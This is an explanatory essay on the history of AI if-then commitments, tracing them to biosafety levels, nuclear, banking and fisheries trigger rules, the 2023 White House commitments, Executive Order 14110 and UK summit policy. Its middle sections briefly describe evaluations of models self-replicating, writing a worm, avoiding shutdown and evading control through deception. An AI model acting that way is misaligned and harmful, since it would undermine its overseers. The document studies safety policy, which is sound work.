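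The right biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. Under US guidance, a laboratory can do some tests at level 2 on samples that may contain tuberculosis bacteria, but it needs level 3 to grow the bacteria, which greatly increases their number.

These levels grew partly out of a dispute over recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected, and in 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

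The scientists at Asilomar agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment, and that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous ones. Containment could be physical, such as an airlock, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Another source was an earlier system from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which sorted microbes by hazard and matched precautions to each class. In 1984 the two agencies published a joint manual with the four biosafety levels.

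The Asilomar episode resembles an if-then commitment more closely than biosafety levels do. Scientists paused their experiments, agreed on safeguards and resumed once the safeguards were in place. Some experiments required a weakened bacterium that did not yet exist, so they had to wait until someone had bred one and the NIH had approved it. But the participants had no test for the danger and relied on judgement. The NIH relaxed its guidelines considerably within a few years as scientists came to think they had overestimated the risk.

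### What Anthropic took

Anthropic's first policy described its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety levels. The policy borrowed the numbered levels and the principle that precautions become stricter as the danger increases. As in biosafety, each level meant a set of precautions, so calling a model "ASL-3" meant that it needed ASL-3 precautions. A model could move down a level if, for example, defences against biological attack improved.

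Anthropic itself noted that the pathogens at the highest biosafety level already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. It expected to need levels beyond the fourth. When it announced the policy, it also predicted frequent revisions, "unlike the relatively stable BSL system".

Biologists also usually know which organism they will be handling before they choose a laboratory, whereas Anthropic was training models whose level might change partway through training. It therefore needed regular tests, a safety buffer and a rule for pausing, none of which it could copy from the biosafety levels. The announcement credits ARC Evals (now METR) with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that inspired Anthropic's approach. ARC's job advertisement had also paired a trigger with a safeguard a year before the announcement. Anthropic most likely took the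 format from biosafety and the rule about when to stop from ARC Evals.

The announcement also compares the policy to safety testing in the car and aviation industries, in a passage reassuring customers that their use of Claude would not change. The comparison may only have been meant to explain the policy, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic borrowed anything from either industry.

Anthropic borrowed more directly from information security. It based its security commitments on a forthcoming report from the research organisation RAND, and referred to existing standards for secure software and outside audits. For ASL-4, it guessed that it might need rooms built to intelligence-agency standards. These safeguards were easier to borrow than most because a model's weights are a computer file, and companies and governments have long experience protecting valuable files. No field had equivalent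 experience checking whether an AI system would try to undermine its makers.

### Four older trigger systems

A US nuclear plant's licence includes "limiting conditions for operation", which list the equipment that must be working and the readings that must stay within limits. Each condition has a required action and a deadline. At a typical pressurised-water reactor, if more than one gallon of coolant a minute is leaking from an unidentified source, operators have four hours to reduce the leak. If they fail, they must shut the reactor down in stages, reaching a cold shutdown within 36 hours. If one of the emergency diesel generators fails, they typically have 72 hours to repair it before they must begin the same staged shutdown. For problems the list does not cover, a default rule requires operators to start moving towards shutdown within an hour.

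The generator rule closely matches the last component of an if-then commitment, the duty to hold back if a safeguard is missing. The deadlines are harder to find in AI policies. Anthropic came close in its 2023 policy, where it promised to promptly close any newly discovered way around an ASL-3 model's safeguards, for example within half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur. That deadline was harder to check than one of 72 hours, because nobody knew how long a catastrophe would take.

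US banks have been subject to "prompt corrective action" since the early 1990s. In the 1980s regulators had often let insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses were much larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The main ratio divides it by the bank's assets, weighted by risk:

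| Bank's condition | Ratio that triggers it | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Total capital of at least 10% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Some limits, for example on taking deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stronger measures, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
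| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Normally, regulators take over the bank within 90 days |

The full rules also use several other ratios. A bank with $90 million of capital and $1 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 9%. If it loses $15 million of capital and its assets hardly change, the ratio falls to about 7.5% and the bank has to produce a plan. The law was designed to limit regulators' discretion as much as banks', because regulators had kept waiting to act. The first AI policies left that discretion with the companies.

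In fisheries, a harvest control rule sets the amount of fishing according to the estimated size of the stock. Let *B* be the stock, *T* the level at which cuts begin and *L* the level at which fishing stops. Between *L* and *T*, a common form of the rule sets the fishing rate at

normal rate × (*B* − *L*)/(*T* − *L*).

Suppose a fishery rule starts cutting the fishing rate when the stock falls to 40% of its unfished size, and lowers it steadily until fishing stops at 10%. At 25%, boats may fish at half the normal rate. A small error in the estimate then changes the permitted rate only a little, so there is less to gain by arguing over it. Most AI thresholds work more like steps, where a small difference in a test result can decide whether a release goes ahead. A 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that cross national boundaries requires governments to set reference points like these and decide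 in advance what they will do if a stock passes them.

Adaptive policy planning is a method for making decisions whose consequences are deeply uncertain. Walker, Rahman and Cave proposed in 2001 that governments adopt a policy, identify what could make it fail, and choose "signposts" to monitor. Each signpost has a trigger, a value at which the government takes a planned action, ranging from a small correction to rethinking the whole policy. Haasnoot and colleagues extended this approach in 2013, using Dutch water management as an example. They mapped sequences of policies, with tipping points at which one policy stops meeting its goals and planners need another ready.

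An invented example shows how the timing works. A dyke is adequate until the sea has risen 50 cm, and raising it takes 15 years. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, work has to start by the time it has risen

50 − (1 × 15) = 35 cm.

If the sea rises twice as fast, the trigger falls to 20 cm. Anthropic's safety buffer covered only the gap between tests, not the time needed to build a missing safeguard.

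### Did the founding texts cite them?

Four texts from 2023 and 2024 did much to establish the idea of if-then commitments. They drew on other fields as follows:

| Text | What it cites from other fields |
|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Product testing for food, drugs, airliners and cars; virus research that gives pathogens new abilities; a paper on safety engineering |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Biosafety levels; information security standards |
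| METR, September 2023 | No precedent from another risk field |
| Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, 2024 | Biosafety levels, in a quotation from Anthropic; RAND's work on security |

None of them cites nuclear operating limits, prompt corrective action, harvest control rules or adaptive policy planning. RAND is a possible link to adaptive policy planning, since Walker and his co-authors worked at its European branch. But different people wrote the security report, on a different subject, and a shared employer is not enough to show influence.

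Karnofsky was actively looking for precedents, so he may have known of some he didn't cite. In *Seeking paid case studies on standards*, posted on 26 May 2023, he offered to pay for short studies of standards in other industries, to help with standards for AI. Nuclear safety was one of his examples. Rose Hadshar spent about 40 hours that summer on one of the studies, *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*. In June 2024, Karnofsky published the collection of several dozen studies in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards*, including work on the international rules for bank capital.

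Hadshar wrote the study for Karnofsky, who was helping METR with its proposal, and METR was advising Anthropic. Anthropic could have learned about biosafety this way, but it could equally have known about the levels already, as many people do. The basic rule cannot have come from the studies, because ARC had published its example in 2022. The studies may have influenced details, but Karnofsky had not yet written up his reflections on them when he released the collection.

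In his 2024 primer, Karnofsky called if-then commitments "very new, with little mature science to draw on". This is fair of tests for dangerous capabilities but less fair of the "then" half, since other fields had decades of experience with what happens when a rule requires people to stop doing something profitable.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The older systems mostly measure something whose connection to harm is well understood. A bank with little capital can absorb only small losses, and a reactor that loses too much coolant overheats. Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomous replication also had exact numbers, but their connection to harm was much less clear. The test had five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm that would spread to poorly protected computers on a test network. A model passed a task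 if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks (three of the five).

Some of the uncertainty is chance. A model that succeeds at each task one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing any particular task in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the tasks are independent, it would reach the threshold in about three out of four runs of the whole test. Anthropic could reduce this problem by running more attempts, but that would not show how likely a model that passed three tasks was to spread in the real world, or whether two would have been a better threshold. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

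This uncertainty also affects what happens after a model crosses a threshold. METR (2024) argued that the right response would often be to pause and develop better tests, instead of adopting protections against a danger that might not exist. It also warned that a company under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wanted. A reactor operator who sees a high reading can check whether the gauge is faulty but can't redefine what counts as a leak.

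The other fields also have past failures to learn from. Bank regulators can study thousands of failed banks, and fisheries scientists can test a harvest rule on simulated fish populations fitted to years of catches. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI risk estimates have few past incidents to draw on and that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, because companies know more about their models and governments know more about potential attackers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) concludes that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may produce a very broad range and no clear line. It recommends generous safety margins and setting "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for better data.

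This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Fish stocks can only be estimated, and scientists overestimated the cod stock off Newfoundland for years before Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Bank capital is easier to measure, but it tends to fall only after a bank is already in trouble. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the financial crisis. Experience has not produced agreement on acceptable risk either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which limits on the yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

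Adaptive policy planning is the best answer to the objection that trigger rules need a long record of failures, because it was designed for situations without one. It still needs a signpost, an indicator that planners can measure. For example, they may not know how fast the sea will rise, but they can measure how far it has risen, and they know roughly what a flood would do.

### Could someone else have applied the rule to AI?

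Trigger rules appear in fields as different as banking and fishing. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have taken their risk thresholds from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators used aviation data to work out an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit, partly because the data was good. Someone with a background in nuclear or financial regulation could therefore have proposed a trigger rule for AI without reading anything by Bostrom or Barnes, so the general form of an if-then commitment is not good evidence that AI safety researchers were needed to come up with it.

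An outsider would still have had to decide what to measure. The obvious candidates were things people could already count, such as training computation, users or reported accidents. A rule based on accidents could work for common, limited harms, but it would trigger too late for a catastrophe. Before a rule can depend on whether a model can copy itself to a new server, someone has to think of that threat and build a test for it. That work is a more distinctive contribution than the rule itself, and the older fields had no substitute for it.

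The precedents are less encouraging about timing. Congress passed the bank rules after hundreds of savings institutions had failed, and the UN agreement on fish stocks followed the collapse of several major fisheries. Nuclear operating limits and the Asilomar rules came before any comparable disaster, but governments already knew from the bomb what nuclear technology could do. There had been no such demonstration before Asilomar, where scientists working in the field called for a halt. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but Asilomar is the closest to AI in 2023.

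## What did the 2023 White House commitments require?

On 21 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first policy, President Joe Biden announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their most powerful new models for dangerous capabilities, but the commitments didn't specify what they had to do if they found one.

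The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to:

1. Red-team their models, internally and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns.
2. Work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff.
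4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways for people to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated, such as watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

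### What companies had to test for

The red-teaming commitment covers all major public releases of new models within its scope. Companies promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways a system could make it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon. The list does not mention nuclear weapons.
- Cyber capabilities, such as helping someone find or exploit a flaw in software. The text adds that these abilities can also be useful for defence, so a company might reasonably leave them in.
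- The effects of tool use and of systems interacting, including any ability to control physical equipment.
- Whether models can "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'".
- Harms to society, for example from biased or discriminatory systems.

The fourth item names an ability that ARC had tested in GPT-4 a few months earlier, but omits the detail that made ARC's test informative. Barnes's threshold involved earning money, renting servers and avoiding shutdown. Read literally, the White House wording would cover a model that copies a file when someone tells it to.

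The companies that joined in September signed a slightly different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which requires attention to these subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That condition makes sense for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone grow a pathogen. But it is somewhat circular for a general-purpose model, because a company may not know whether biological risks are relevant until it has tested for them.

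Both versions also commit companies to publishing the results of adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". The phrase implies that some results would show a model to be unfit, but neither version specifies any. Suppose a company found that its new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Releasing the model would conflict with the companies' duty, stated in the preamble, to make sure their products are safe, and with a general promise to manage risks. But none of the eight commitments would require the company to add a specific safeguard or delay the release.

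### The only threshold

The text contains one threshold, which determines the models it covers. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It gives no measure of overall power, such as computation or test scores.

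The promise to protect model weights comes closest to a fixed safeguard. For every unreleased model in scope, a company must limit access to staff who need it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. But these protections do not depend on test results, whereas Anthropic's later policy required stronger security for a model that reached ASL-3 than for one at ASL-2.

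The July wording also excluded new models from companies behind the leaders unless they were more powerful than any model already released. Suppose the best released model scores 80 on some measure of overall power, and a rival whose best model scores 60 then builds one that scores 79. The new model is outside the July scope, although it is nearly as capable as the best released model and a big step up for its developer. The September version covered such models by comparing each new model with the same company's "current most advanced model". Without that change, several of the new signatories might never have had a model in scope.

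### Who drafted the commitments?

The public record shows who took part in the discussions but little about who wrote which line. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to a readout from the White House (2023), President Biden dropped in, and the officials present included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, the science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and his deputy, Bruce Reed. The group discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them and protection against attacks, all of which reappeared in the July text, but the readout does not mention thresholds.

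An official had briefed reporters the evening before, in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). The official said that red-teaming had been very successful in cybersecurity and that the administration was working to adapt it for language models, so the method, at least, did not have to come from AI safety researchers. Asked about risks, the official mentioned self-driving cars, cybersecurity, bias, surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs, but not biological weapons or self-replication. Those two may have gained prominence over the next ten weeks, but an answer on a press call is unlikely to cover everything that worried officials.

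Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI that June, said in a 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network that the administration raised the need for commitments at the May meeting and then worked on them with the companies, which "came back in July" with the result. He credited civil society groups with the idea of publishing a report on each model. According to aides cited in The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, former president Barack Obama also helped by preparing companies to accept testing before release.

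Some critics thought the companies had too large a part. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, argued in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that established firms could shape such rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. The administration also consulted civil rights and union leaders, among others. On 20 June Biden met eight experts in San Francisco. Press reports collected in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) name six of them, none known for building evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The six include the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for her work on bias in AI.

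The self-replication item most likely came through the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both let ARC test their models for this ability, and OpenAI had described the test in its report on GPT-4 that March. But an official could have read the report and added the item without a company suggesting it. No published draft or memo shows who proposed it.

### Claims about effective altruist donors

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk. The largest of these donors is Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's former employer, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics have argued that this money bought influence over Biden's AI policy.

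According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, then a White House official, brought Buchanan in from a Georgetown University research centre under a law that lets the government borrow outside experts. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote that staff hired this way might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders". Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

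The documents are good evidence of how the White House hired Buchanan but much weaker evidence of what he did there. The newspaper's main example is restrictions on selling chips to China. The newspaper also acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

The other claims concern RAND, which Matheny went on to lead. Politico reported in late 2023 that RAND researchers had influenced Biden's October executive order on AI. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarises the report, which also found that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Even if that is true, other people at RAND may have contributed.

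None of this reporting contains evidence that the donors shaped the July commitments. Officials who had worked with people concerned about catastrophic risk were plausibly more willing to include biological weapons or self-replication. But the companies could have suggested both subjects, and much of the rest of the text, such as the promises on watermarks and bias, reflects concerns that many other groups shared.

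### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make part of the voluntary arrangement compulsory. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government their training plans, their measures to protect the weights, and their red-teaming results, which again included tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.

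The order defined the models it covered partly by what they could do. Examples of the abilities it had in mind were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, much as refusal training did not lower a model's level under Anthropic's policy. But there was no agreed test for such abilities, so until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order relied on compute thresholds:

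| What the company had | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | A capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between machines |

A cluster at the limit would take

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

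or just under 12 days, to train a model at the main threshold if it ran at full capacity. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, it would take about a month. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Like the July commitments, then, the order was aimed at models more powerful than those already on sale.

A company that crossed one of these thresholds had to send the government information. The order didn't specify any test result that would block a release, and Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that it "doesn't limit what they can develop". He later described the administration's approach as a "light touch" in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). The government might have learned that a model was dangerous before the public did, but it would have needed another legal power to stop the company from releasing it.

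The reporting system was never finished. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) describes the change as a move from oversight to deregulation and innovation.

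The revocation did not cancel the voluntary commitments, which the companies had said they intended to keep until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force.

### Did companies keep the commitments?

When the White House announced the commitments, Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" to enforce them. But the government assigned nobody to check compliance, and academics produced the first detailed assessment of all the signatories two years later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in each of the 16 companies' own public disclosures up to the end of 2024.

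Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements in all. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring was informative but still depended heavily on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

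The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The individual scores it describes fit the lower figure, since three companies met two of the three indicators and two apparently met one, for 8 points out of a possible 48. The best average, 92% for watermarking and related methods, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks.

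Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the listed risks. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public safety information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up after the executive order.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish much, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so the scores partly measure openness.

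High scores are also weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. The automated part of the search covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, and OpenAI had been using outside experts to test GPT-4 since 2022. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish what they did to meet each commitment, perhaps within six months, and say which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

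## How did the UK come to ask companies for thresholds?

Fourteen weeks after the White House announced its commitments, the UK government published a list of practices for AI companies that went further. Companies would set thresholds in advance, decide which safeguards each threshold required, and prepare to pause if those safeguards were missing. By then Christiano was advising the government and ARC Evals was one of its partners, so the people who had designed responsible scaling policies could speak to officials directly. The officials were also preparing for an international summit and needed it to produce results.

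### Hogarth's Taskforce

In June 2023 the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a new Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce had an initial £100 million, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

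Hogarth described the taskforce's first eleven weeks in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a UK government progress report of 7 September that also announced the unit's new name. When he arrived, Donelan's department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. By September the team's researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them. Some had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research.

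Only two of the seven advisory board members, Yoshua Bengio and Christiano, were AI researchers. Three were senior national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives for the summit. ARC Evals was to help assess "risks just beyond the frontier" before the summit. Other partners included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, which would develop tests of AI's social effects.

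The progress report is mostly about building a team that could test models. Hogarth argued that without one, companies would be "marking their own homework". He did not propose thresholds, pauses or planned safeguards. A government that only wanted to know what models could do might have stopped at testing.

### The smoke alarm

On 4 September, the UK government (2023) set out its aims for the summit, which included discussing further how to "operationalise risk-mitigation measures" at frontier AI companies. Donelan was more specific in a speech at the CogX festival in London in mid-September, where she invited developers to put forward plans for "responsible capability scaling". TechInformed explained that a developer would state which risks it would monitor and what it would do if it found them, which might mean slowing or pausing its work until it had better safety mechanisms. Donelan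 wanted this to become as common as having a smoke alarm in the kitchen.

Donelan was speaking in a largely empty arena, according to the Startups.co.uk article *‘We want AI to be successful because of our regulations’* (2023), and climate protesters interrupted her. ARC Evals cited the speech in its explanation of responsible scaling policies, dated 26 September and now on METR's website. The explanation begins by mentioning consultations with "several parties", and a footnote there cites the speech along with Anthropic's announcement and a press release from a California state senator.

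Donelan therefore used the term in public about a week before Anthropic published its policy and two weeks before ARC Evals published its explanation. ARC's job advertisement of 2022 shows that the researchers didn't take the idea from her, and the footnote suggests that it reached her through private conversations. The footnote is fairly good evidence of contact, although it doesn't name her department as one of the parties and may have been added when METR edited the page in October.

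That month, Donelan asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas, the first of which was responsible capability scaling. Anthropic answered in a letter dated 5 October, which it later published as *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023).

### What the government asked for

On 27 October 2023 the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes 42 practices in the same nine areas. Six of the areas correspond to promises that many of the companies had made in July, and the government added capability scaling, misuse prevention, and training data controls. It called the document a potential menu, not mandatory policy, and left companies to judge which practices suited them.

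Under the practice on thresholds, a company would describe in advance the results that would trigger particular actions, specifically enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. For example, a company might decide to restrict a model to vetted security firms once the model could break into a certain test network unaided. Two people reading the logs should agree on whether it got in, but they might disagree about a vaguer threshold, such as whether the model was "significantly helpful to hackers".

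The seven practices on capability scaling cover nearly everything in METR's text of a month earlier:

| Subject | METR, September 2023 | UK government, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Specific observations showing that it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue scaling | "Risk thresholds" that the company sets in advance, links to dangerous capabilities and defines by testable observations |
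| Safeguards | The protections needed to contain catastrophic risks | Specific safeguards for each threshold, then a check on how much risk remains |
| Testing | Procedures for catching early warning signs promptly | Risk assessments before development and deployment, with lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early |
| Stopping | Be prepared to pause until protections improve | Take certain steps only if the safeguards are in place, and prepare to pause training or reduce customers' access |
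| Accountability | Let outsiders check and criticise, and avoid rushed or opaque changes | Possible board approval, named people responsible for key decisions, and outside verification |
| Telling the government | Required if the company continues despite unacceptable danger | Report when a model meets a threshold, and again before deploying it |
| Reckless competitors | In some cases the company may continue, if it has tried everything else and admits the danger | No exception |

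The last two rows show how the government adapted the proposal to its own needs. It wanted to be told about dangerous models routinely, and it left out the clause that would let a company continue because its rivals were worse. It also applied the approach to more ordinary harms than the catastrophes METR was concerned with. One of its examples is a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud.

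Some of the language comes from older kinds of regulation. The government suggested that a company might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase in British health and safety law. The government's account of thresholds combined a limit on acceptable risk with a list of dangerous capabilities. Koessler and colleagues separated the two the following year.

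The government probably drew on more than METR's text. Anthropic's policy, also public by then, had a safety buffer, a role for the board, and separate precautions for possessing a model and for deploying it. All three have counterparts in the government's list. The government said the document consolidated thinking from research institutes, companies and civil society, and the table is consistent with that.

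The practice on pausing is the weakest. A company could "make preparations to pause" by writing a contingency plan and warning its customers, and then never pause. The practice on safeguards is stricter because it would commit a company to go ahead only with the agreed protections in place. A company that picked the pausing practice from the menu without the safeguards practice would have no duty to stop.

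### Researchers with a proposal, ministers with a deadline

Safety researchers in and around the Taskforce may have given the government the idea of asking for thresholds. Christiano was on the Taskforce's board before Donelan gave her speech, and he reviewed the summit's discussion paper, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). But he was one of eight reviewers, and according to a note in the paper, the panel only provided comments. The panel also included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so the government was listening to a wider group than the people who had developed the policies.

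The other explanation is that ministers wanted a result from the summit and took the proposal that was ready. Sunak had said in June that he wanted the UK to be the global hub of AI safety. When the government published its aims in September, the summit was only eight weeks away. That was too soon to pass a law or negotiate a detailed treaty, but the government could ask companies to publish their policies without doing either. Donelan told reporters at Bletchley Park, the summit venue, that she expected "some agreement with companies" on capability scaling, according to AJ Bell's *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’*. After the summit, she told the House of Commons that by getting companies to publish their policies the government had gone "further than any country ever has", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records.

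The deadline helps explain why ministers moved quickly, more than why they asked for thresholds with safeguards attached. They could have held a respectable summit with the White House list and an agreement to test models before release, both of which they also pursued. Neither would have led them to ask for thresholds. That idea most likely came from the researchers, directly or through Anthropic. The published documents don't show who suggested the term to Donelan, and it could have been Christiano, someone at ARC Evals, a company or a member of her own staff. But the researchers had been promoting the same idea to companies for months without a government asking for it, and the summit gave ministers a reason to take it up that autumn.

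### How the companies answered

Six companies published their answers on 27 October, and the UK government later added a seventh, from Inflection. In its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government described capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action", though only Anthropic had published a policy on it.

That was one finding of a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. The 15 researchers compared the six answers with the government's 42 practices. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet, and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84.

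| Company | Score | Policy on capability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published in September |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Not published |
| Meta | 48% | Not published |

One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so Google DeepMind and OpenAI were one point apart. The total is also a weak measure of how companies did on thresholds, because the seven practices on capability scaling were worth 14 points, and a company that scored nothing on them could still have reached 83%, slightly more than Anthropic did. Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too broadly. No company met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being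 able to withdraw a model quickly.

In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares assessed how good the policies were rather than whether they matched the list. He judged that none came close to adequate and that he would give every company an F, though some would get "a much higher F" than others. He ranked Anthropic first, closely followed by OpenAI, and Meta last. His colleague in the exercise, Matthew Gray, had read the answers more closely and rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal. Gray also persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft, because DeepMind had discussed the risk of someone using its models to make a biological weapon and Microsoft had not mentioned catastrophes.

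Soares thought most of the government's requests were reasonable. He welcomed companies saying when they would pause, but objected to the default, under which a company keeps building more capable systems until a test reveals a problem. He would have preferred companies to stay where they were unless they could point to indicators that they needed to go further. Anyone who shares his view that further progress is unacceptably dangerous should agree, but people who think the danger is still uncertain have less reason to, since his rule would stop work on many models that turn out to be harmless.

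His other criticisms don't depend on his pessimism. The government had not asked for independent assessments of risk, so the public would have to take each company's word that it was being careful. Soares suggested panels of actuaries, the specialists who price risk for insurers. He also asked what would happen if the leading companies stopped because their tests had triggered while smaller groups were not far behind. METR's escape clause was one answer, though Soares would not have liked it, and the government's document didn't offer any.

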